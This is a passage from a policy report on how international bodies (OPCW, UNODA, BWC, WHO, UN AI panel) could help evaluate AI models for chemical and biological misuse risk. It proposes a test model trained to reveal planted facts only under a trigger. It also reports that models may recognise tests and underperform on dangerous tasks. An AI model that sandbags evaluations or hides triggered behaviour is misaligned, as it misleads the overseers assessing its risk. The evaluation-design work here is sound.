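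Using biology as a stand-in for chemistry can be a cautious choice. If models become dangerous in biology first, a company that then strengthens its safeguards in both fields will protect chemistry early. This approach fails if models become dangerous in chemistry first or if the new safeguards cover only biology. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 and describes the model's expanded safeguards as biological. The model's existing protections may be adequate for chemistry, but an outsider could not tell from the CB-1 label.

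A biological test can miss chemical risk when it is used as a stand-in for a chemical test. In Amazon's study, uplift was lowest in biology, so a biological test alone would not have revealed that the chemical result came close to the company's threshold.

Companies and researchers have chemical tests to choose from. The table shows the main ones that osint4cbrne lists, plus DualChem, the more recent benchmark from Scale AI and the US centre.

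| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| WMDP, chemistry section | Multiple-choice knowledge related to chemical weapons |
| ChemBench | Chemical knowledge and reasoning |
| ChemSafetyBench | Properties of chemicals, their legal status and requests to make them, in more than 30,000 prompts |
| SOSBench | Responses to hazardous requests in six sciences, including chemistry, in 3,000 prompts |
| DualChem | Knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses, in 600 questions |

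Biology gets more attention than chemistry in some of this work. WMDP, for example, has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. But the number of questions is a poor guide to a test's quality, and 408 well-chosen ones could be enough to compare models' knowledge of chemistry.

At least one risk framework also has a separate chemical threshold. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets it at 43.3%, the score of human experts on WMDP's chemistry questions, according to osint4cbrne. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A model could cross the threshold with more than half its answers wrong, and the result would not show whether it could help anyone make a weapon.

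The larger gap is in testing whether models help with practical work. According to the OPCW, making highly toxic chemicals has traditionally been difficult because it requires hands-on experience, access to ingredients, specialised equipment and supply chains. That experience includes working out why a reaction failed and moving from a small batch to a large one. A virus or bacterium can multiply, but someone making a chemical weapon has to produce the whole quantity, so a biological test would not show whether a model helps with that.

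None of the five benchmarks measures whether a person succeeds in a laboratory. The trial with 153 novices measured this for biology, using a harmless virus, but no public chemical trial of similar size appears to exist. The criticism is therefore largely correct about the practical steps, where chemical and biological weapons differ most, though it is too broad if it means that nobody tests chemistry.

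A chemical trial would need a safe substitute for the real process. Participants could make a harmless compound through reactions that fail in ways similar to the real ones, then repeat the work at a larger scale. The OPCW's chemists could help choose the compound without publishing what it represents. They could also judge whether the substitute leaves out the hardest step.

osint4cbrne also wants benchmarks for people who look for chemical weapons programmes. A model would receive trade records, satellite images and company documents from publicly known cases, mixed with similar material from legitimate industry. Evaluators would measure how many real cases it found and how often it raised a false alarm. The OPCW is well placed to help with this, since the working group wants it to use AI on the same kinds of public information. But the test would show how useful a model is to an inspector,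 so it could not replace a misuse test.

### How the OPCW tests its laboratories

The OPCW relies on designated laboratories to analyse samples that inspectors send away from a site. A mistake could lead to a false accusation against a government or hide a real attack, so the Convention requires at least two laboratories to analyse such samples. The OPCW checks their skill with regular proficiency tests, which work as follows:

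1. A laboratory that helps to run the test adds known chemicals to materials such as soil, water or wipes. It also prepares blanks, which look the same but contain none of these chemicals.
2. The participants receive the samples without knowing what is in them. They have 15 days to analyse them and send a report.
3. They must support each identification with at least two different analytical techniques.
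4. A second laboratory helps the OPCW to compare the reports with what was in the samples. A participant that finds every scored chemical and provides adequate evidence gets an A. One that misses a chemical gets a lower grade, and one that reports a relevant chemical that was not there fails.
5. Participants can comment on the preliminary evaluation before the OPCW issues the final one.

To become designated, a laboratory needs at least two As and a B in its three most recent tests, as well as accreditation from an outside body under the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025. It must keep taking the tests to remain designated. If its recent results fall below the required level, the OPCW suspends it and sends it no real samples until it performs well again.

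Using three tests makes it harder for a weak laboratory to succeed by luck. Suppose that a good laboratory has a 90% chance of an A and an 8% chance of a B each time, while a weaker one has a 50% chance of an A and a 30% chance of a B. The chance of getting three As, or two As and a B in any order, is:

a³ + 3a²b

where a is the chance of an A and b the chance of a B. This gives about 92% for the good laboratory and 35% for the weaker one. After a single test, the weaker laboratory would have had an 80% chance of an A or a B.

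The OPCW helps laboratories that do not yet meet the standard. Since 2002 it has run programmes for laboratories in developing countries, and the current one pairs them with more experienced laboratories for visits, mentoring and technical support. The working group wants to copy this for AI by pairing member states with different levels of skill. The same arrangement could help poorer members of the Network, such as Kenya.

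### A similar test for AI institutes

The Network's joint exercises showed that institutes could get different scores from the same model because of faults in their own methods. A proficiency test would check for such faults directly, but its organiser would need test material with a known answer, and nobody knows everything that a frontier model can do.

The simplest material would be a set of written answers, some with deliberate mistakes. Specialists could write 40 plans for a harmless chemical process, put one serious mistake in each of 20, and leave the other 20 correct as blanks. Every institute's graders would then look for the mistakes. An institute that missed half the mistakes would probably overestimate how much a model helps people, while one that marked many correct plans as wrong would probably underestimate it.

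The organiser could also send records of an AI evaluation with planted faults, such as a wrong file name or a scoring program that misses correct answers. The Network's institutes found both kinds of fault in their exercises, but only after comparing or reviewing their results. A proficiency test would show which institutes could find such faults on their own.

In a more ambitious version, the organiser could train a small open model on invented facts about a fictional chemical, and train it to reveal them only when asked in a certain way. Each institute would receive this model and an otherwise identical one without the hidden facts, and would have to report which model contained the facts and what they were. This would test how well institutes draw out a model's abilities, which the first exercise showed can change a score considerably. But an institute could become good at finding planted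 facts and still miss a dangerous skill that a frontier model had acquired in ordinary training.

The rule about two techniques would also be useful. The OPCW explains the same principle for chemical sensors, saying that two sensors that measure different properties are unlikely to be wrong about the same substance. If each was wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. Two language models that grade the same answers may well make the same mistakes, so a chemist's verdict or a practical task would be a better second check than another AI judge.

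The comparison partly fails because a company may update an online AI model during a test without telling users, whereas a chemical sample can stay the same throughout. An organiser can avoid this by giving every institute the same downloadable model, but the most capable models are often not available to download. Institutes would then prove their skill on weaker models than the ones they most need to test.

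Leaks are a more lasting problem. The OPCW can use different chemicals in each test, and a laboratory that remembers the last round still has to do the analysis. AI test questions that reach the internet can end up in the training data of later models, and a company that runs the model on its own computers can record the questions sent to it. The organiser would therefore need specialists to write new questions for every round. Old test records with planted faults would be safer to share, because they need not contain any current questions.

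A negative result is also less conclusive for an AI model than for a chemical sample. Chemists can determine whether a chemical is present, within the detection limits of their instruments, but a model that fails a task today may succeed tomorrow because someone wrote a better prompt. A proficiency test can show that an institute is careful, but it cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

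Finally, the OPCW's test has consequences because the OPCW decides which laboratories receive its samples. AI companies usually decide who tests their unreleased models, and a company might even prefer an institute that misses problems. For the scheme to have similar consequences, governments would need to agree to rely only on institutes with good recent results.

### What the OPCW could take on

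The OPCW is well qualified to help with the chemical parts of an evaluation. Its specialists know which ingredients and equipment matter, and they could review threat models and grading guides. They would probably need police or intelligence experts to describe how a small group might obtain materials and avoid attention, because most of the OPCW's work concerns governments and declared industry.

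The OPCW's knowledge of AI is still limited. The working group used AI to help write its report's glossary, which describes a large language model as a program that uses "knowledge bases and inference rules". Those are features of expert systems, an older kind of AI. The mistake does not affect the recommendations, but it suggests that the OPCW should run model tests with an AI institute rather than alone.

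The group's proposed system for reading declarations would give staff practice in evaluation. Drawing on the IAEA's experience with a similar system, the OPCW recommends checking it against documents with known contents and setting an error rate that triggers a review. Both are ordinary parts of evaluation, and staff could learn them on a task where they can verify every answer.

The OPCW's mandate is less clear. The working group states that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but suggests that it could contribute to certification standards for preventing misuse in chemistry. Reviewing a test method for ISO and IEC would fit that role well, but judging whether a company may release a model would not.

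Members can widen the mandate without unanimous support. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objection, to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Convention also covers any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on the official lists, so members could reasonably treat chemicals designed with AI as part of the organisation's existing subject matter. But a divided vote could lead some members to reject the test results, and wide acceptance of those results is one of the main reasons for involving the OPCW.

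Limited capacity may be the main constraint on what the OPCW could contribute. About 90 states send declarations, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwritten pages, so staff have to enter the data manually. In March 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported "restoring 241 industry inspections" and more regular funding for work in Syria. The OPCW would struggle to justify a large AI laboratory if it is short of money for inspections.

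Comparing graders would cost much less, since the OPCW would need neither powerful computers nor access to unreleased models. It could begin with a few harmless sample answers and volunteers from AI institutes and companies. Interested governments could pay for the work, as with the working group. Companies would be free to refuse, because the Convention places its obligations on states. A government that wanted its developers to take part would have to require it in national law.

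## What UNODA, the Biological Weapons Convention and WHO could contribute on biological risk

No international organisation does for biological weapons what the OPCW does for chemical ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the weapons but did not create a body to check whether its members comply. Talks on a protocol that would have added one ended without agreement in 2001. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works on disarmament, says the treaty needs three things: institutions, verification and a way to review new science. Anyone who wants international help with biological tests of AI models therefore has to draw on several bodies, each with only part of the expertise or authority.

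### What UNODA can and cannot do

The convention's only permanent staff belong to the Implementation Support Unit, a small team within UNODA. They organise meetings, collect the reports that members exchange to build confidence, and help governments apply the treaty. Members decide what the unit does. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), a draft plan to strengthen the convention, would have the unit run more training courses and maintain an online platform. The unit would also gather scientists' views on new technology, but only within its existing mandate and resources. It could not build or run a biological benchmark with so small a team and such limits on its work.

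UNODA's main strength is convening governments that rarely cooperate elsewhere. Its programme for a treaty meeting in August 2026 included a simulation of an AI-enabled outbreak, designed for diplomats with no technical background. It also listed a 45-minute briefing, organised by a think tank, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in which staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory would explain what current models can and cannot do in biology. Few other meetings let diplomats from so many countries question American and Chinese developers together, though they could hardly check the developers' claims in that time.

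UNODA also keeps the lists of experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance for the UN Secretary-General's investigations. Since the late 1980s, any member state has been able to ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack. In 2013 the Secretary-General used this arrangement to send a team to Syria, with staff from the OPCW and WHO.

Some people on these rosters could help review an AI threat model because they know how a deliberate outbreak differs from a natural one. But governments nominated them to investigate attacks, so UNODA would probably need those governments' agreement to use the rosters for anything else. Investigating an attack also requires different knowledge from judging how far a novice would get in preparing one. UNODA has no laboratories or AI testing team, so it could host a review of a test, but others would have to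 run the test.

### The proposed advisory mechanism

Members of the convention have traditionally relied on occasional expert panels and papers from national delegations for scientific advice. *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025) found that only twelve states and one group of states submitted papers on science or scientific advice between the review conferences of 2016 and 2022. A country with few specialists of its own would therefore have learned mainly from the papers of a few other governments.

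At the 2022 conference, members decided to develop a permanent advisory mechanism. The proposed design has three parts.

| Part | Who could take part | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Review Group | Scientists from every member state | Discuss new developments and report to members each year |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts | Turn the discussions into reports and advice |
| Temporary working groups | Specialists, including people from outside the Review Group | Study one subject for a fixed period |

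The large group would give every country a say, and the small committee could write a coherent report. Members' compulsory contributions would fund the mechanism, supplemented by voluntary donations, and each review conference would decide whether to renew it. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, points to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board as one model. The board's 25 members serve in a personal capacity, which helps keep them independent of their governments.

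AI evaluation would fit best in a temporary working group, which could recruit people who test models. UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* includes two proposals that would bring AI into the convention's work. Cassidy Nelson wants members to make AI and the life sciences the mechanism's first theme, because companies update models within weeks while diplomatic cycles take years. Geoffrey Otim proposes a common framework for AI tools that design biological molecules, covering safety filters, access and audits. Members could adopt Nelson's proposal by choosing a theme, but Otim's would require governments and companies to accept common rules, which an advisory body could suggest but not impose.

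The Review Group would be open to almost 190 member states, so it could safely discuss only definitions, study designs and reporting formats. Discussing threat models would require a smaller group of vetted experts, and the mechanism's current design does not appear to include secure arrangements for such discussions.

### The negotiations in 2026

A Working Group open to all members has been negotiating the mechanism since 2023, as part of a larger package on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus, so one state can block the result. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, describes how the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, marks text in green once members have formally agreed to it and in yellow if they have agreed only in informal talks.

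| End of session | Share of the draft agreed |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | About half, formally |
| February 2026 | About 75%, formally or informally |
| August 2026 | 93.5%, formally or informally |

The percentages make agreement look closer than it is. Even the green text lapses if members cannot agree on the whole report. A disputed sentence about voting can also matter more than several pages of routine wording. On the first day of the August session, some delegations refused to confirm text they had accepted informally.

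In February the members capped the Reporting Committee at 25 people but could not agree on how to appoint them. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) points out that under the most popular option, the mechanism's chair would have to prepare a list of candidates before the review conference had created the mechanism. Members also disagreed about how to replace an expert who left. If the expert's government chose the replacement, committee members could look like government representatives.

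They resolved many of these details in August. Under the revised text, the Review Group would report every year, and each review conference would receive a compilation covering five years. Members also agreed on text about setting up temporary working groups and replacing committee members. They had more difficulty with political questions, several of which have little to do with science:

- Must the new bodies decide everything by consensus, which would give each state a veto?
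- Can the members' annual meeting take decisions, or only the review conference, which normally takes place every five years?
- How far can countries restrict exports of biological materials and equipment?
- Must every measure for checking compliance be legally binding?
- Can the fund for international cooperation accept money from donors that are not members, such as the EU?

Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority supported the general direction of the talks. The United States also blocked agreement on some points in August. It was the only delegation not to join consensus on wording about geographical and gender balance among the experts, and the only speaker to oppose donations from outside the membership.

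These disputes affect AI evaluation because members must accept the package as a whole, so an argument over export licences could stop them from creating a scientific body whose terms they have almost settled. In *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, Stiefel and Essix (2026) also describe export controls as deeply contested and question whether August's progress was enough to finish on time.

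The Working Group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the review conference in 2027. Meyer wants that conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, because members might otherwise wait until the next one in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that the process "risks imploding" without one.

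Guthrie reports that some delegates have begun to discuss using another forum if the talks fail. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Scientific advice could support investigations of alleged attacks under that treaty. Members would avoid the argument over balancing a scientific advice mechanism with one for peaceful cooperation, but they would have to begin a new negotiation.

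### The Trieste simulation

Scientists have already rehearsed how such a body might examine AI. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes a two-day meeting in Trieste, Italy, in February 2024, organised by a network of scientific academies with the US National Academies. Thirty-eight participants from 32 countries acted as the smaller expert committee. Participants in an online meeting the previous November had acted as the larger group and narrowed the questions.

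After three briefings, participants split into two groups to discuss how AI could help or harm international cooperation, biotechnology and security. They considered AI-assisted protein design immediately relevant to the convention, because tools for developing medicines could also help someone design toxins. They suggested that a temporary working group study it, and that the future mechanism prepare a basic guide for diplomats on AI tools.

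Participants noted that traditional biological threats may offer easier routes than new ones designed with AI. An evaluation that covers only the design of new threats could therefore miss the help a model gives with traditional ones.

The simulation showed that experts from many countries can discuss AI and accept a common account within days. It is weaker evidence of how an official mechanism would work. Participants were invited, spoke under a rule against attributing remarks to individuals, and did not attempt any recommendations. They therefore did not have to settle how to appoint experts or what kind of reports experts should write, both of which later troubled negotiators. The organisers also judged the exercise's success themselves.

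Parts of the 2024 account have aged quickly. One limitation the participants listed was that protein design tools did not scale to more complex systems such as viruses. Opening the August 2026 session, Meyer cited recent reports of people using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The two statements concern different tools, but a diplomat who relied on the earlier account could have underestimated what had become possible. Even annual reports would need a date on each claim about AI, and the experts would need a way to issue corrections between reports.

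### WHO and the UN BioRisk Working Group

UNODA and WHO lead the UN BioRisk Working Group. In its first phase, which ended in November 2022, the group surveyed how prepared UN bodies were and wrote guidance on responding to biological attacks. It then tested the guidance in an exercise for senior staff. According to UNODA, the current phase particularly emphasises deliberate threats and includes work to fit a biological emergency plan into the UN's general rules for crises.

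Most of this work concerns how UN bodies would respond during or after an attack, while AI evaluations examine how someone might prepare one. The group could still help evaluators define serious harm. Its exercises may show which kinds of outbreak would overwhelm the response, and evaluators could use that information to choose which scenarios to test. The group could also provide a route for warnings. If an institute found that a model gave substantial help with a particular disease agent, health authorities might want to review their stocks of medicines before the finding became public.

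WHO has developed a Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool, based on its 2022 framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. According to UNIDIR, the tool takes users through a series of steps, then produces a risk score and a list of priorities. It has one version for countries and another for institutions. The score concerns gaps in governance, such as missing rules or weak oversight, so it cannot show whether an AI model is dangerous. Users also assess themselves, so a government might overlook its own weaknesses.

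The tool could nevertheless improve baselines, which depend partly on local controls. Forman and colleagues cite a 2021 index in which 183 of 195 countries had no national oversight of research that could be misused to cause serious harm. With governments' permission, WHO could combine their results and describe common gaps without identifying any country.

WHO's knowledge of disease may be even more useful. Its specialists study how infections spread, how severe they are and which treatments work, all of which affect how much harm a successful attack would cause. WHO also inspects the two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, that hold the remaining stocks of smallpox virus, so it has some experience of sensitive sites. But like the OPCW, it would need police or intelligence specialists to describe the attackers.

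The United States withdrew from WHO in January 2026, which is a further difficulty because many of the leading AI developers are American. These companies could still consult WHO's specialists voluntarily, but they might hesitate to show confidential tests to an organisation their government has left.

### Material for a biological threat model

Some of the most relevant work for AI evaluators comes from outside the UN. At an event that UNIDIR and the support unit held in August 2026, the verification organisation VERTIC and King's College London presented a study of hypothetical biological weapons programmes. The researchers borrowed acquisition path analysis from the IAEA, which uses it to work out how a state might obtain material for a nuclear weapon. They mapped routes from obtaining a biological agent to turning it into a weapon and identified what outsiders might be able to observe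 along the way.

Their purpose was to compare ways of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, but evaluators could use a similar map to choose which tasks to test. Evaluators need to consider several routes because an attacker can pick the easiest one. In this invented example, an AI model helps with only one of two routes.

| | Chance of success by route A | Chance of success by route B | Best available chance |
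|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| With the model | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |

A test of route B alone would find a tenfold increase in the chance of success. But an attacker who already knew route A was easier, and could try only one route, would be just twice as likely to succeed. If the model had raised route B's chance of success to only 0.4%, the test would have found a fourfold increase even though the attacker's best chance had not changed.

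The result would be different for an attacker who did not know which route was easier. The model could raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% just by recommending route A to someone who would otherwise have chosen route B. Evaluators would miss this kind of help if they gave every participant a fixed plan.

Several organisations could contribute to such a threat model.

| Source | What it could contribute | What would still be missing |
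|---|---|---|
| UNODA's rosters | People who know how to investigate suspected attacks | How novices prepare |
| WHO | Effects of diseases, common gaps in oversight | Attackers' motives and methods |
| VERTIC and King's College London | Possible routes and observable signs | A novice's chance of success at each step |
| RAND's Risk Index Observatory | A graded scale of risk for AI tools used in biology | Whether untrained people can use the tools |
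| IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation | Information on how companies screen orders for DNA | Routes that need no ordered DNA |

None of these sources gives novices' actual success rate, so evaluators need trials like the one Hong and colleagues ran with novices in a laboratory. WHO or UNODA could help choose the tasks for a similar trial in another country, and a university or research institute could run it.

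### The NTI and Concordia AI working group

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Concordia AI have set up an informal group on AI testing, the AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice. It will bring together experts from organisations in China, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States that develop or run biological evaluations. SecureBio provides technical advice. NTI does not name the participating organisations in its announcement, but it invites others to get in touch.

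The group plans to compare published evaluation methods, then develop shared terms and a minimum list of details that every report should contain. It has four more specific aims:

- explain what biological evaluations measure and how they relate to threat models
- identify when people can compare results from different systems and settings
- separate what a result shows about a model's abilities from what it suggests about biological risk
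- examine how standards of evidence and thresholds affect the use of results

Assessing a model's abilities separately from the risk they pose could make it easier for countries with different threat models to agree. American and Chinese testers, for example, could agree that a model answers virology questions better than specialists do, even if one side thought the main danger came from untrained individuals and the other worried about well-equipped groups. Each government would then have to explain why it considered the result serious or harmless.

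The group plans to publish its findings, voluntary reporting rules and research priorities, but does not appear to have published any yet. Its reporting rules could overlap with STREAM, the standard that SecureBio researchers helped to write. A second set of rules with slightly different criteria would add to developers' work and make reports harder to compare. It would be more useful for the group to start from STREAM, find out where Chinese testers disagree with it, and publish changes that would let both sides use it.

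An informal group can do this without settling the disputes that have delayed the treaty talks. Its participants don't need a common position on export controls, and they work for organisations that already design or run the tests. They could agree on terms and reporting rules before the convention's new mechanism first meets. The group is therefore a better place to start work on methods, although its value will be unproven until it publishes something that testers use.

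However, the group cannot replace an official process. It draws its experts from four places, none of them in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and governments in those regions may not trust conclusions they had no part in. It also cannot require a company to follow its rules or provide access to an unreleased model. Because it starts from published methods, it may learn little about the classified or confidential tests, where countries differ most. American and Chinese participants would also have to follow their own countries' secrecy and export laws.

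The group could test the reporting rules on real evaluations without waiting for the advisory mechanism, which could later bring them to a wider audience. Scientists in the Review Group could comment on the rules, point out where they do not suit poorer countries, and recommend a revised version to governments.

### Whether expert advice has to wait for states

Critics can reasonably argue that the treaty's consensus process is too slow for AI. Members set aside 60 working days over four years for the whole package, and by the end of August 2026 they had used 55 without finishing. Even if they approve the mechanism in 2027, they will still need to appoint the experts and choose a subject, so a first report on AI might not appear until 2028. By then, developers would probably have replaced the models the experts first studied.

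Supporters can reply that experts can advise without every government's agreement. The Trieste participants discussed AI more than two years before negotiators settled the mechanism's reporting schedule. Speakers at UNIDIR's August event, some with experience of other advisory bodies, said that recording dissent in a final report can be more useful than forcing agreement. Recording dissent would suit AI evaluations well. If three biologists thought a harmless substitute task was realistic and two thought it left out the hardest step, testers would know which part of the experiment to repeat with a different task.

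This reply is convincing for advice on methods, but governments still have to act on the advice. Forman and colleagues note that international advisory bodies often have limited access to national decision-makers and depend on delegations to take their findings home. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) observes that perhaps only a handful of the diplomats present in February had received the training on scientific advice offered before the 2022 conference, because most of those trained had since moved to other posts. Diplomats need some understanding of an evaluation before they can use it, so UNODA's simulations and briefings can be valuable even though they produce no test results.

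The mechanism could also inherit the problem it is meant to solve if its experts had to adopt every report by consensus, because a government could press its own nominee to block an unwelcome finding about a model. Members had not agreed on the general role of consensus by the end of the August session. A mechanism in which any expert could block a report would be slower than the NTI and Concordia AI group and might be less independent. If experts could publish their disagreements, the mechanism's wide membership would become an advantage, because countries without AI laboratories could nominate people to question the methods used by countries that have them.

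WHO and UNODA could start on a smaller scale before the convention's members decide. WHO could lend a few disease specialists to a testing institute to review scenarios, and UNODA could invite the institute to explain its methods at the convention's meetings. Both organisations would need money and their leaders' approval, and UNODA would have to stay within its present mandate. Neither step would require the convention's members to agree on export controls or verification.

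## Whether existing UN bodies or a new agency should coordinate

WHO could lend disease specialists to a testing institute and the OPCW could compare graders, but neither could ensure that these efforts were coordinated or that governments used the results. The three main options for coordination are a light network of existing bodies, a UN forum informed by scientists, and a new agency with powers to test AI models. The table shows what each would do with a test method, such as a trial of whether a model helps novices plan a chemical process.

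| | Network of existing bodies | UN forum informed by scientists | New agency with testing powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the method | Members compare the methods they already use and map their terms | Scientists review published methods and point out weaknesses | Agency staff write or adopt one method |
| Running the test | National institutes, or members that have the equipment | National institutes | Agency staff, or national institutes that the agency audits |
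| Checking the result | Members compare results voluntarily | Scientists compare published results | The agency audits the test and can repeat it |
| Responding to a dangerous result | Members warn governments | Governments discuss it | The agency reports it under rules that its members have accepted |

Governments could combine these options. For example, scientists at a UN forum could review results that a network had collected, without waiting for a new agency.

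### A network of existing bodies

The UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, which ITU and UNESCO lead, already connects many of the relevant organisations. In October 2023, two senior UN committees asked for a white paper on which existing UN institutions and rules could apply to AI. The working group wrote it, and the heads of the UN's organisations later welcomed it.

The group found that no single type of institution suits every task in AI governance, and recommended that the UN continue with a "networked approach". According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, the group also wanted UN bodies to build their own AI expertise and set up "sandboxes", or controlled trials, to develop common approaches to risk assessment. Several agencies could use a sandbox to try a draft test method on the same model and find the method's faults before a standards body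 adopted it. The agencies would need engineers, computing power and access to models, which few UN bodies are likely to have.

The white paper also warned against copying the systems for nuclear energy, shipping and civil aviation too closely, because AI is more decentralised. This is a reasonable point, but more than 40 UN entities wrote the paper, and they had an interest in recommending that UN entities keep the work.

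Since then the group has helped with diplomacy more than with testing. ITU coordinated preparations for a UN conference on AI in July 2026 and continues to draw on the group for expertise, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. The group does not appear to have compared its members' test methods. It consists of UN entities, so the OPCW and the Network's institutes would probably need an invitation to take part.

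### What an earlier project achieved

International agencies have agreed on a common vocabulary for a related subject before. In 2015 a UN counter-terrorism working group, chaired by the IAEA and co-chaired by the OPCW, began a project on responding to chemical and biological attacks. McGrath describes three phases of the project in *Leveraging competencies and expertise across international organizations*, a conference poster from the OPCW.

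| Period | What the agencies did | What they produced |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 to February 2016 | 17 organisations met and worked through three invented attacks | A map of who does what, and a glossary of more than 60 terms |
| August 2016 to May 2017 | 15 organisations took part in an exercise in January 2017 | 18 recommendations and an independent evaluation |
| January 2022 to December 2023 | Three workshops on sharing information, linking emergency centres and sending teams | A network of contacts, a list of resources and an optional checklist |

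The fictional attacks were a toxic chemical release, an outbreak of a disease that spreads from animals to people, and an outbreak that led a government to request a UN investigation. The January 2017 exercise then simulated the international response to another fictional attack, including what the agencies would tell the public.

Working through scenarios can reveal differences that a drafting committee would miss. For example, one agency might call an outbreak "confirmed" once doctors have diagnosed the disease, while another might wait for a laboratory to identify the organism. Both definitions are sensible, but the difference could lead the agencies to send their teams at different times.

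Agencies and testing institutes could write a glossary for AI evaluations in much the same way. They could agree on definitions of terms such as "baseline" and "uplift", then apply them separately to the same test records to find any that needed revising. The definitions would need to be more precise than those for emergency response, because responders can clear up a misunderstanding by telephone, while someone comparing two published scores a year later may have no way to check what a term meant.

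The project's first phase took only 14 months, which suggests that agencies can agree on terms quickly. The evidence that a glossary improves their work is weaker, because McGrath does not report how often misunderstandings occurred before or after the agencies adopted it, and the OPCW was describing a project it had helped to run.

Keeping the cooperation going was harder. More than four years passed between the second and third phases. When the agencies resumed, they produced voluntary tools and were still discussing formal agreements. They concluded that they needed regular contact and measures that were easy to sustain. An AI glossary could become outdated in a gap that long, so one organisation would need permanent responsibility for updating it.

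### A UN forum informed by scientists

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that could give test methods a wider audience. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Two are from the United States and two are from China. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a conference where governments discuss the panel's findings with companies, researchers and others.

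The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* explains that the panel reviews existing research and does none of its own. The panel must give governments useful evidence without telling them which policies to adopt. It could therefore compare two published test methods and explain their faults, but it could not rerun a test or require anyone to use the better method.

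The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes evaluation as critically underdeveloped. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that companies choose to share. Companies also set their own risk thresholds, without standardised evaluations or outside verification. The panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", and contrasts this with the independent testing of medicines and aircraft.

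Some of the problems it describes would affect every institute, however well it was organised. AI models may recognise that they are in a test and perform worse on dangerous tasks, either because someone instructed them to or by their own choice. The panel suggests three responses:

- create new tests continually, with tasks that a model has to carry out in a realistic environment
- examine the model's internal workings for signs of hidden behaviour
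- monitor how people use the model after release

An outside evaluator can examine a model's internal workings only if the developer provides much deeper access than an ordinary user has. Realistic tests also cost more to build than sets of questions. The panel's suggestions would therefore make evaluation more expensive when most countries cannot afford even the simpler tests.

The panel also recommends that evaluators assess the whole system, including its tools and users, not just the model. This is good advice for a government buying a chatbot. For CBRN risk, evaluators would also have to test open-weight models with their safeguards removed, because users can remove them too.

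The United Nations report states that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is "poorly understood". The panel lists chemical and biological misuse among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, but does not list nuclear or radiological misuse.

The panel's mandate covers only non-military uses of AI. It can study whether a model would help a terrorist make a chemical weapon, but not whether it would help an army's weapons programme do so, even though an evaluator might use identical questions in both cases. This exclusion makes the panel less useful to a government whose main concern is another state, though it may have made agreement on the panel easier.

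The panel worked much faster than a standards committee. It first met in March 2026 and published its report on 1 July, after more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. Members had to agree broadly with the text but did not have to endorse every point. The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), and it can publish short briefs on urgent subjects in the meantime. The planned subjects include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, but not CBRN tests. A brief comparing methods for measuring uplift would be a practical addition.

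### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel presented its findings on 6 and 7 July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue, which was open to all 193 UN member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked building their own capacity as their top priority, while most other groups ranked safety first.

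These aims are closely connected in AI testing because a government that wants to know whether a model is safe needs people who can test it or at least understand someone else's test. Speakers in Geneva said developing countries need help with evaluations, rules for buying AI systems and ways to report incidents. Urvashi Aneja, founder of an Indian research organisation, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides, according to ITU.

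The Dialogue is poorly suited to settling the details of a test method. It lasted two days and covered subjects from jobs to human rights. Some participants in a later discussion at Brookings, a US research organisation, found it abstract, although others saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. The General Assembly has so far approved only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

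A forum could still collect results between sessions. The Global Observatory describes a system in which national authorities assess their own risks under common guidance and send the findings to the UN. WHO uses this approach for epidemics, and the IAEA uses it for nuclear risk. AI institutes could report their baselines, settings and scores while keeping CBRN test questions in their own countries.

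The quality of such reports varies between countries, and some arrive late or incomplete. The UN would also need to avoid combining results from different tests into one score. Many countries would lack an institute and have little to report. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

### An "IAEA for AI"

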